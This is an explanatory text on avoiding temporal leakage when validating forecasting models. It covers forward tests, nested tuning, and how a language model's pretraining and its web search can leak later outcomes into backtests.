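In a 2019 study, Cerqueira and colleagues compared 11 ways of estimating a model's future loss on 62 real series, including electricity use, river flows, air quality and share prices. Each series had between about 950 and 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily values. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then retrained the model on that whole 70% and treated its loss on the remaining 30% as the true loss. The model was a set of rules, each with a linear formula, that predicted the next value from recent ones. Repeating the study with a penalised linear regression and a random forest led to similar conclusions.

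Four of the methods were forms of cross-validation with ten groups: shuffled, blocked, shuffled with neighbours removed, and blocked with neighbours removed. The other seven kept the data in time order. One was a single hold-out, which trained on the first 70% of the data and tested on the rest. Another, the repeated hold-out, picked ten random dates, and for each it trained on the 60% of the data just before the date and tested on the 10% just after it. Three tested on successive blocks, with a growing window, a sliding window, or a growing window that skips one block. The last two tested on one value at a time and retrained after each, with a growing or a sliding window.

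Cerqueira and colleagues also ran the methods on three kinds of simulated stationary series, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each. They ranked the methods by how close each estimate came to the true loss:

| Data | Best average rank |
|---|---|
| Simulated, each value depends on the previous three | Growing window with a skipped block, then the other two block methods |
| Simulated, each value depends on the previous shock | Blocked cross-validation with neighbours removed |
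| Simulated, with a yearly season | No clear winner |
| 31 real series classed as stationary | Shuffled cross-validation, then repeated hold-out |
| 31 real series classed as non-stationary | Single and repeated hold-outs |

Shuffled cross-validation was among the worst methods on the non-stationary series. Across all 62 series, repeated hold-out had the best average rank, and blocked cross-validation was the best of the four forms of cross-validation. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the loss, and the forward methods tended to overestimate it. The overestimate is expected, because most forward methods test models trained on less data than the final one.

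The single hold-out was the worst method on the first kind of simulated series. Cerqueira and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured cross-validation partly because they compared its average over several rounds with a single hold-out. They also cite a 2018 study of Twitter data that all three of them co-wrote with others. It found no significant difference between the best form of cross-validation and the best forward test, but shuffled cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation.

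Hold-outs did well on the real series partly because of how the study defined the true loss. The study trained a model once and had it predict the last 30% of the series without retraining, which is a fixed-window test. A hold-out does the same on a smaller scale, while the methods that retrain after each block measure how a model performs with regular retraining. A lender that retrains every three months might have found the block methods closer to its own results.

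The evidence about stationary series is also more limited than the number 31 suggests, because nine of them are daily share prices of aerospace companies, which tend to rise and fall together. The study shows clearly that shuffling can fail on changing series, but it gives weaker support for shuffling stationary ones.

Skipping a block gave the best rank in only one of the three simulations. This is not evidence against the lender's gap, because no outcome in the study was late. The model received each true value before predicting the next. The skipped block served only to make the training and test data more independent, and it meant testing an older model trained on less data. The result fits the earlier advice to make the gap exactly as long as the delay in use.

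A split can estimate the loss badly and still rank models correctly. If two models have true losses of 1.10 and 1.12, estimates of 1.30 and 1.34 are far too high but rank the models correctly, while estimates of 1.11 and 1.10 are close but rank them in the wrong order. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) tested how well ten methods choose among 50 models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the best model for only 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% expected from a random pick.

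The mistakes raised the error only slightly, because many of the models were almost equally good. On average, the chosen model's error was 0.28% to 0.58% above the best model's, depending on the method, though the difference was considerably larger for short series. The study also compared averaging each model's errors over several test periods with averaging its ranks. Averaging ranks prevents one period with huge errors from deciding the outcome, but the two approaches performed about equally well.

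Cross-validation has also done well in simulated financial markets. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a 2024 comparison found that combinatorial purged cross-validation was better than other methods at limiting the risk of choosing an overfitted strategy, one whose good test results are due to chance. Forward testing remains the industry standard for simulating trading realistically.

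The combinatorial method, also from López de Prado's book, tests on several blocks at once. With six blocks and two tested in each round, there are 15 possible pairs, and each block is tested in five of them. The analyst can combine the results into five complete passes through the record, each with its own score. The lender could compare these scores to see how much they depend on which months the model trained on. But all five passes would cover the same 44 months, so good scores would not show how the model would perform in a recession that the record doesn't contain.

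## Tuning the model without spoiling the test

Every model in the lender's forward test trains only on records whose outcomes were on file at the time. Future information can still get in if the lender uses the test scores to pick settings such as the length of the training window or the depth of the decision trees.

Suppose the default rate again jumps from 2% to 6% at snapshot 37, and the lender compares a 3-month training window with the full history on snapshots 33–44. For snapshots 33–41, both models forecast about 20 defaults per 1,000 loans, because neither has trained on data after snapshot 35. For snapshots 42–44, both train on data up to snapshot 38. The 3-month window then forecasts about 47 defaults per 1,000 loans and the full history about 22, while the actual number is 60. The short window has the lower average error, so the lender adopts it and reports its score.

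But the lender would have had to choose a window for the first of these models at month 33. The default rate had been 2% for as long as the lender had records, so the full history was the better choice because it averages out more noise. The short window looks better only because of the defaults in months 43 to 47. Using them to pick the window for month 33 is temporal leakage, even though no model trained on a record from the future.

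### The best of fifty settings

Choosing settings by their scores on the test period inflates the reported score even when conditions never change. Suppose the lender tries 50 settings that are all equally good, with a true AUC of 0.75. Their test scores differ only by chance, and the lender picks the highest, which tends to be above 0.75.

According to Li, the best-scoring of N equally good settings looks better than it is by up to about s√(2 ln N), where s is the standard error of one score. For N = 50, this limit is √(2 × 3.91) = 2.80 standard errors. The average excess is somewhat smaller, at 2.25 standard errors if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

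| Settings tried | Limit | Average excess, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 s | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 2.15 s | 1.54 s |
| 50 | 2.80 s | 2.25 s |
| 1,000 | 3.72 s | 3.24 s |

The lender's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 for one test period of three snapshots, and so about 0.02 for the average of four periods. The best of its 50 settings will have a test AUC of about 0.795 on average, below the limit of 0.806. If the model it already uses has a true AUC of 0.77, the lender will replace it with a worse one.

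The errors of real settings are correlated, because the lender scores them all on the same loans. An unusually easy test period raises every score but doesn't affect which one is highest. If any two settings' scores have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the variance is specific to each setting, and the average excess falls from 0.045 to about 0.014.

The size of the test matters more than the number of settings tried. Going from 50 settings to 1,000 raises the limit by a third, while testing on one period instead of four doubles it. Roth found an average inflation of 0.040 from choosing among only ten configurations, so the effect can be large on ordinary datasets.

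Li adds that choosing the settings with the best score makes any other leak worse, because it favours the settings that exploit the leak most. If the lender forgets to leave the gap, for example, very deep trees that can recognise individual loans will score higher than shallow ones, and the lender will pick them.

### Train, validate, refit, skip the gap, test once

The remedy is to choose the settings on a validation set that precedes the test period. This is called nested tuning, because each round of the forward test contains a smaller forward test of its own. For the test on snapshots 33–35, the lender would proceed as follows:

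1. Train one model for each candidate setting on snapshots 1–23.
2. Skip snapshots 24–26 and score every candidate on snapshots 27–29.
3. Take the setting with the best score and train a new model with it on snapshots 1–29.
4. Skip snapshots 30–32 and score this one model on snapshots 33–35.

The four rounds look like this:

| Train candidates | Skip | Validate | Refit | Skip | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
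| 1–23 | 24–26 | 27–29 | 1–29 | 30–32 | 33–35 |
| 1–26 | 27–29 | 30–32 | 1–32 | 33–35 | 36–38 |
| 1–29 | 30–32 | 33–35 | 1–35 | 36–38 | 39–41 |
| 1–32 | 33–35 | 36–38 | 1–38 | 39–41 | 42–44 |

The second gap, between the candidates' training data and the validation set, is easy to forget. Without it, the training and validation outcomes would overlap, and settings that let the model recognise loans would score best in validation. The lender would then pick a bad setting and end up with a bad model. The final test score would still be accurate, because the test period is untouched.

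Because of the gap, the candidate models are also validated 4 to 6 months after training, which is when the final model will be used. A setting that works well one month after training may not work well five months after.

Refitting in step 3 adds the newest data to the training set. Without it, the lender's model for snapshots 33–35 would be the winning candidate, trained only up to snapshot 23, which is 10 to 12 months earlier.

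The first round's test snapshots, 33–35, become validation snapshots in the third round. This is legitimate because their outcomes are on file by month 39, and the lender would use them the same way in practice. The chosen setting may differ from round to round, so the average score describes the whole routine of tuning and refitting. In the example of the jump in defaults, the last round validates on snapshots 36–38 with candidates trained on data up to snapshot 32. All the candidates forecast about 20 defaults per 1,000 loans, so the lender has no reason to prefer the short window. In the test, the forecast is then too low by 38 defaults per 1,000 loans, as it would have been in practice.

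Three validation snapshots contain only about 25 distinct defaults, too few to tell similar settings apart. The lender can instead average over four validation periods, covering snapshots 18–29. The first period leaves only snapshots 1–14 for training, and such short training sets favour simple models, as Li warned about short windows.

If the lender dislikes the test score, changes something and runs the test again, the test period has become a validation set. The lender can then wait for the outcomes of snapshots 45–47, which arrive in months 49 to 51, and use those snapshots as a new test period. Li also cites a 2015 result by Dwork and colleagues that analysts can reuse a test set many times if they see results from it only through a mechanism that adds enough noise to hide the influence of any single record.

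### When a random validation set produces the better model

A time-ordered validation set does not always lead to the best model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual advice to shuffle the data before setting some aside for validation, unless their order carries information worth keeping. It gives the example of a series of product reviews, where the analyst may want to train on the earlier reviews and validate on the later ones.

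Cai and Ye compared random and time-ordered validation sets on the eight TabReD datasets. TabReD's own split trains on the older records and validates on the newest ones before the test. They tried 11 kinds of model with each split, tuning most of them over 100 settings and training each chosen setting 15 times. The random validation set improved results on the future test period by an average of 2.17%, measured as a rise in AUC or a fall in the typical size of the error.

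Cai and Ye traced this to two causes, using three of the neural networks. The first is that the time-ordered split keeps the newest data out of training. When they kept the validation and test sets the same and moved the training data closer to the test period, results improved by 1.62%. The gain was largest, 2.19%, for a network that predicts by looking up similar training records and so needs recent ones.

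The second cause is that the validation set is closer in time to the training data than the test set is. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and the analyst keeps the version that scores best on the validation set. The usual stopping rule for these datasets ends training when the validation score has not improved for 16 epochs (Cai and Ye, 2025, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*). If the validation records come from just after the training period, details that will soon be out of date still improve the validation score, so the network keeps learning them. Moving the validation set further from the training data, without changing the training or test sets, improved results by 0.59%.

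Cai and Ye then designed a split that removes both problems. It trains on the newest data and validates on older records that lie about as far before the training data as the test period lies after it. In their experiments, validating on the earlier side performed 0.91% worse than validating on the later side, but this loss was smaller than the gain from training on newer data. The new split beat TabReD's by 2.18%, nearly the same margin as the random split.

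Scores were also much steadier with the new split than with random validation. Compared with TabReD's split, the spread of scores between repeated runs was 16.7% larger with the new split and 154% larger with random validation. Part of the difference arises because Cai and Ye used three different random splits for random validation, while the new split has only one version, so its spread reflects only the random starting point of training.

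The gain averages about 2% but differs widely between datasets. For XGBoost, random validation raised AUC from 0.576 to 0.620 in predicting whether shoppers redeem an offer, and it lowered the error in predicting house prices by 7%. On the other six datasets, the average change was −0.1%. According to Cai and Ye, the two datasets with large gains also have records spread most unevenly over time. On the loan-default dataset, which is closest to the lender's problem, random validation lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.863 to 0.845, while the new split gave 0.864.

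The lender could copy the new split by validating on snapshots 1–3, skipping 4–6 and training on 7–29. As in purged cross-validation, it would have to leave the loans used for validation out of the later training data.

### How much refitting recovers

TabReD's split loses the newest data only because the final model never trains on the validation set. Refitting puts those records back, so it should recover most of the 1.62%, and perhaps more, since it also enlarges the training set. It can't recover the 0.59%, because the refitted model still uses the settings and stopping point that the lender chose on the validation set. If the two effects add up, refitting would recover about three quarters of the advantage of random validation.

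*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark with 142 tabular datasets, gives some support to this reading. For datasets with a time order, it cuts the training period into eight blocks and validates on each in turn. Each traditional model's final prediction is the average from the eight versions trained this way, which together have trained on every record, including the newest. Random validation blocks also keep the newest data in use, but they gave slightly worse results than blocks matched to the task, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The comparison pools time-ordered datasets with datasets that hold out whole groups, such as hospitals, so it doesn't show how much time order alone contributes. *Beyond IID* also calls the best way to validate on time-ordered data an open question.

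In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of refitting directly. They tested recommender systems on all data after a single cutoff date and tried three kinds of validation data from before it: the latest period, the complete histories of 1,024 randomly chosen users, and each user's last item. The table gives NDCG@10 for one neural network on two datasets, beauty product reviews and online shop clicks.

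| Dataset | Validation data | Validation score | Test score | Test score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Latest period | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Beauty | Random users | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Beauty | Last item of every user | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Clicks | Latest period | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.160 |
| Clicks | Random users | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| Clicks | Last item of every user | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.129 |

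Before refitting, validating on random users gave a better model than validating on the latest period, which resembles Cai and Ye's results. Refitting removed this difference. On the beauty reviews, it raised the score of the model validated on the latest period from 0.022 to 0.040, the same as for the model validated on random users. An analyst who can refit therefore loses little or nothing by validating in time order.

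Refitting can also lower the score, as it did by 12% on the clicks when the validation set held the last item of every user. For the other two kinds of validation data, Gusak and colleagues found that settings that did well before refitting usually did well afterwards too, with a rank correlation of 0.6 to 0.9. For the last items, the correlation was only 0.4 to 0.6.

### Ranking models with leave-one-out tests

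Most research on such recommenders does not use a cutoff date. Gusak and colleagues reviewed 75 papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found that 77.3% used leave-one-out tests, which hold out each user's last item. On four of their eight datasets, these items span the whole period of the data, so a model may train on choices one user made years after another user's test item.

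To find out whether this changes which model looks best, they trained three neural networks with more than 100 settings each and ranked the resulting models under several tests. They compared these rankings with the one from the test closest to real use, in which a model predicts each item after the cutoff in turn, given everything the user had chosen before it. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

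| Test | τ with the reference | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 86% |
| After the cutoff, last item of each user | 0.83 | 92% |
| After the cutoff, one random item of each user | 0.91 | 96% |
| After the cutoff, first item of each user | 0.62 | 81% |

Respecting the cutoff is not enough, since the test on the first item after it agreed less well than leave-one-out. A cutoff usually falls between a user's visits, so the first item after it starts a new visit. In one dataset of film ratings, the median time since the user's previous rating was about 245 days for these first items, compared with 11 seconds for all ratings. The test therefore mostly measured how well models predict the behaviour of users who have just returned.

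The same study compared three validation sets by how closely their rankings of models matched the final test's ranking, measured by τ. When the test used the last item after the cutoff, τ was 0.79 for the latest period before the cutoff, 0.75 for the last item of every user and 0.74 for random users. With the reference test, the three values were closer, at 0.80 to 0.83. The latest period had the highest τ in both cases, but the other two did better on the beauty reviews.

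### Matching the validation set to the decision

The lender should choose between models by validating them in time order, with the second gap, over several periods. The advantage in ranking is small in Gusak's data, so the number of defaults in the validation set may matter more than its exact position. If the data are credibly stationary, purged cross-validation inside the training period provides many more validation records, but Li advises confirming the result on a later test period that was not used to make any choices.

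The stopping point depends more on where the validation set lies, because a set too close to the training data lets the model train for too long. The nested schedule places it correctly. No validation data remains for the refitted model, so the lender trains it for the number of trees or epochs that worked best in step 2, averaged over the validation periods. Random validation makes sense for a large network that is too expensive to train twice, since it keeps the newest records in training, but the lender should then hold out whole loans. Otherwise, near copies of the held-out records in the training set would make the validation score keep rising as the model memorised the loans.

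Neither use makes the validation score a fair estimate of future performance. Choosing the model with the best score inflates that score, and a validation set from the same period as the training data adds more error. In the table above, validating on random users gave a score of 0.074 on the beauty reviews, while the refitted model scored 0.040 on the test. Validating on the latest period gave 0.044, which was much closer.

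A random split can misjudge the accuracy of a model's probabilities even when it correctly estimates how well the model ranks cases. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* also measured calibration error, the average distance between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. For logistic regression, it was 0.0051 with a random split and 0.0092 on the next day. For a second training period, the random split gave the same AUC as the next day, but about half the calibration error. This pattern held across random seeds only for logistic regression. A lender that sets money aside according to its forecasts would be misled by the random split's calibration error, and checking the AUC would not reveal the problem.

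The lender should therefore quote only the scores from the outer test periods, which it hasn't used to make any choices. If it runs several versions of the whole procedure and quotes the best, even that score can be too high. By Li's formula, with five versions and a standard error of 0.02, the excess in AUC could be up to 0.036.

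## Testing language models on past events

The lender can split its data, leave a gap and tune correctly, and still test a model trained on later events, if somebody else trained part of it. Suppose the lender uses a language model to estimate, from recent news, how likely each borrower's employer is to fail, and adds the estimate as an input. The language model's developer has already trained it on text from across the web, a stage called pretraining. If that text runs to month 46 and an employer went bankrupt in month 35, the text probably mentions the bankruptcy. When the lender asks for an estimate as of month 33, the estimate may reflect that later bankruptcy. The lender's split can't prevent this, because it applies only to the labelled loans.

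A text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers for another model to use, causes the same problem less visibly. If the employer's name appeared in many articles about insolvency in the encoder's training text, the encoder may give it numbers similar to those of other failed firms. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that switching to an older language model does not protect a backtest (a test on past events) if the encoder was trained on later text.

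### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) illustrates how the cutoff matters with a question dated July 1, 2026. The question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The second quarter had ended by July 1, but the outcome still counts as future because the statistics office did not publish the estimate until August 13.

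| Training cutoff | Text the model may have from after July 1 | Is the backtest fair? |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | None | Yes |
| July 31, 2026 | A month of later economic news | No, although the model can't recall the answer |
| September 30, 2026 | Reports of the published figure | No, the model may recall the answer |

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call a question leakage-eligible if it resolves after the forecast date but before the cutoff. Only the last row meets this definition. Wang, Wang and Deng's rule also excludes the middle row, because it requires the forecast date to come after the cutoff.

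### Cancer trials that the models could name

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. To test for recall, Fezzi also gave them each trial's design without its title or registry number and asked them to identify the trial. A model is very unlikely to guess an eight-digit registry number, so a correct one suggests that it remembers the trial.

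| Model | Trials named by exact number | AUC on the 675 trials | AUC on 136 trials resolved from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |

Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was uninformative, since they answered yes for 89% to 99% of trials. But when Fezzi gave them only a trial's title and number, their AUC was within 0.016 of their AUC with the full design.

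Fezzi grouped the 675 trials by the year their results appeared. Every trial had finished its main data collection before Claude's cutoff of June 2026, so neither the oldest group nor the newest tested Claude on future events. Claude's similar AUCs in the oldest group (0.915) and the newest (0.886) therefore don't rule out that the models were recalling known results, although they had seemed to.

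The lower scores on the 136 later trials could reflect less recall of outcomes, but those trials may also be harder to predict. Fezzi therefore compared Claude with GPT-5.5, which has an earlier cutoff of December 1, 2025. Only Claude's training data could include the outcomes of the 93 trials that resolved between then and the end of June 2026. Claude led GPT-5.5 by 0.01 on those trials and by 0.24 on the 43 that resolved later, whose outcomes could not be in either model's training data. If recall explained the lead, it should have been larger on the 93 trials. The evidence is weak because only 9 of the 43 trials stopped early, and developers tend to have little text from the last months before a cutoff.

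### Hindsight in the questions and the search results

A model can also get information about the outcome from the test itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. A backtest built in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because the answer is already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

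Questions written from later news have a related flaw because newspapers mostly report what happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions.

Search adds three more ways for later information to leak into the test. Many forecasting systems look up news before they answer, and researchers ask the search engine for pages from before the forecast date.

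- **Wrong dates.** A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October.
- **Later edits.** El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, asked about North Korean missile launches with a 2021 date limit. The search returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
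- **Rankings shaped by later events.** A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Each page can be genuinely old while the order reveals what later mattered.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how common such leaks are. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions, and a language model graded what the pages revealed. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%. Leaks were more common for older questions, with later information in 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025.

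They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer. They scored the forecasts by the squared loss on the probability, called the Brier score, which is 0.25 for always answering 50%. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The 93 questions were chosen because pages leaked their answers, so leakage would inflate accuracy less on average over all questions.

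### Recall and recency

The usual check for recall compares a model's loss on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its loss on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can wrongly flag a model that has recalled nothing. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human crowd forecasts.

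The cause is recency, meaning that a model has more useful background for events just after its cutoff than for events a year later. This advantage is legitimate. Before the cutoff, recency and recall both lower the loss, and Zhang and Stadie proved that no number of scored questions can separate their effects. If the measured loss is 0.14, the loss without recall could be anything from 0.14 to 1.

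An outside reference can separate them. One option is another model whose cutoff precedes all the questions. Its loss also changes with time, but not because of recall. Figures from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, show how the calculation works:

| Model (cutoff) | Loss on questions from late 2024 | Loss on later questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (about the end of 2024) | 0.136 | 0.23 | 0.094 |
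| GPT-5.1 (September 2024) | 0.204 | 0.21 | 0.006 |

The estimated inflation is 0.094 − 0.006 = 0.088, and adding it to DeepSeek's measured loss gives an adjusted score of about 0.22. This assumes that recency helps both models equally. DeepSeek's later cutoff gave it legitimate background on late 2024 that GPT-5.1 lacked, so 0.088 is probably too high. The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation for one model with a well-matched reference, but an estimated inflation of 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

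The other point of comparison is the cutoff itself. The effect of recency should fade gradually, but recall ends at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in loss there points to recall. To test this, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of an open model on the same documents about 988 questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy trained with the outcomes had a lower loss, by about 0.01 when one document stated the answer, 0.04 when 16 did and 0.063 when 64 did.

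Small amounts of recall matter because the loss is the squared error. If recall raises a model's forecast from 40% to 70% for an event that happened, the error halves and the loss falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with outcomes and 0.012 for the other, but the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted answers were "no", so the copy with outcomes also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them, which made its jump larger. An analyst who used the jump as a correction would therefore have overcorrected.

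Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5, by comparing its backtest with live forecasts from related models. Comparing it with other companies' models gave a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. None of the four models tested the second way showed a significant jump at its own cutoff, but those tests would often miss effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, so they don't rule out a jump.

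### Dating each claim in a forecast

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) examines the reasons a model gives for its forecast. The method splits the explanation into single claims and finds when each first became public. It weights each claim by its effect on the forecast's score, averaged over the different orders in which the claims could be added. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first became public after the forecast date, leaked claims make up 60% of the total weight.

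They applied this to three models and 2,769 questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 after. The table gives the range of leaked shares across the models.

| Method | Resolved before the cutoffs | Resolved after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model the forecast date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Add date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Also check every claim's date and replace leaked ones | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

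No model could have recalled the outcomes in the last column, so nearly all of the 16.7% to 18.5% came from search. Choosing questions after the cutoff is therefore not enough to keep the outcomes from a model that can search the web. Checking the claims raised the Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.015 on the older questions, compared with search alone.

The small figures in the first row may understate recall, because the method detects only what the model writes down. Li, Wang and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. When the models also had to explain their reasoning, at least 98% of the explanations contained no later information, yet the models still did better on questions they could have seen. Without written reasoning, the instruction removed 48% of the gap in loss between those questions and later ones. Some of the remaining 52% may be due to recency or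 a difference in difficulty, but the result does not support relying on such an instruction.

### Remedies and what they cost

Testing a model only on questions from after its training cutoff removes recall, but leaves few questions for the newest models. When several models are compared, the questions must come from after the latest cutoff among them. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that models with recent cutoffs otherwise look artificially strong. The questions also can't be used for later models trained on text from after the forecast date, so Wang, Wang and Deng generate new questions automatically for any chosen date.

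**Live forecasting** prevents leakage because the outcomes don't exist yet. But the lender could not score its forecasts from month 48 until month 52, and scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions differ.

Testers can reduce leaks by filtering or freezing the documents a model can read. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined date filters, a second model that removes leaked results, date limits on data tools and a block on sites that publish the answers. About 1.5% of the remaining search results still leaked later information, and *OracleProto* (2026) found 1.37% in a similar audit. If leaks were independent, a model that read 20 results for each forecast would see a leak in about 26% of its forecasts at the 1.5% rate, though many leaks would not reveal the answer.

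Wang, Wang and Deng built a frozen archive of 20.1 million news pages captured before the forecast date, and its search ranks pages using only statistics from before then. This keeps later edits and rankings from leaking information, but the model can find only pages in the archive. They therefore add live web pages, screened by a reviewer model that sees neither the question nor its answer. A reviewer that knew the answer might withhold a legitimate old forecast because it turned out to be right. Even a filter that works can distort the test. Paleka and colleagues note that an article edited after the event may originally have been misleading, and deleting it removes a source that real forecasters had to deal with. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to confirm that scores from frozen collections agree with live ones.

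A language model can be trained only on text up to a given date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series of such models, the first trained on text up to 1999, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another series with yearly cutoffs. In the largest of these efforts, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. For each test period, the lender could use the newest model whose training text ends before that period, both to read text and to encode it.

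Training only on text from before a cutoff date produces a weaker model. Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, against 69.2% for an unrestricted model of the same size. It came close on some tests but was 27 points behind on easy science questions. Share portfolios built from the dated models' encodings did almost as well as those built from the encodings of models trained on later text, so the restriction may do little harm when the model only supplies inputs. But a test of a small dated model can't show how well a much larger current one forecasts.

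**A model can be trained to ignore later evidence.** In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had a model make several attempts at each forecast and list dated evidence for each attempt. If any attempt used evidence from after the forecast date, training rewarded only reducing the amount of such evidence. If none did, it rewarded accuracy. Across three tasks and two models, the share of leaked evidence fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The outcomes remain in the model, however, and could influence a forecast that cites only earlier evidence. The lender would also have to use the retrained model in practice, because that is the model it tested.

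### How long a gap to leave after the cutoff

The gap for labelled records depends on when their outcomes arrive. For a pretrained model, the lender needs a second gap, between the model's training cutoff and the first prediction, and the cutoff date is uncertain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developer's summary mentions data up to about May 2025, while an audit of the model's behaviour cited in *Re-Search* (2026) estimated July. A stated cutoff can also be too late. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although OpenAI gave a cutoff in mid-2024.

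A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining. Developers then train the model further on newer material such as user feedback, and they can add recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to describe a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on November 15, 2023, though the model might have guessed the date from earlier reports.

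They suggest starting the test a few months after the stated cutoff, or at the model's release date. The training data can't be later than the release date if the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. Suppose the lender's language model has a stated cutoff at the end of month 36 and was released at the end of month 41. The lender can test on snapshots 39 to 44 with a three-month buffer, but only on 41 to 44 if it starts at the release date.

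If there are enough records, it is better to start the test at the model's release date than at its training cutoff. Nobody can use a model before its release, so for predictions dated closer to the cutoff, its background knowledge is more current than it will be in practice. If four snapshots contain too few defaults, the lender can add the earlier two and report them separately, or keep recording live forecasts until it has enough.

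The gap should end on the date the outcome first became public, which may be earlier than the date in the database. Of Fezzi's 136 later trials, 27 had finished their main data collection before 2024, but the registry did not mark them as completed or stopped until December 2025 or later. Some of their outcomes may have been in the news, and in the models' training text, long before then.
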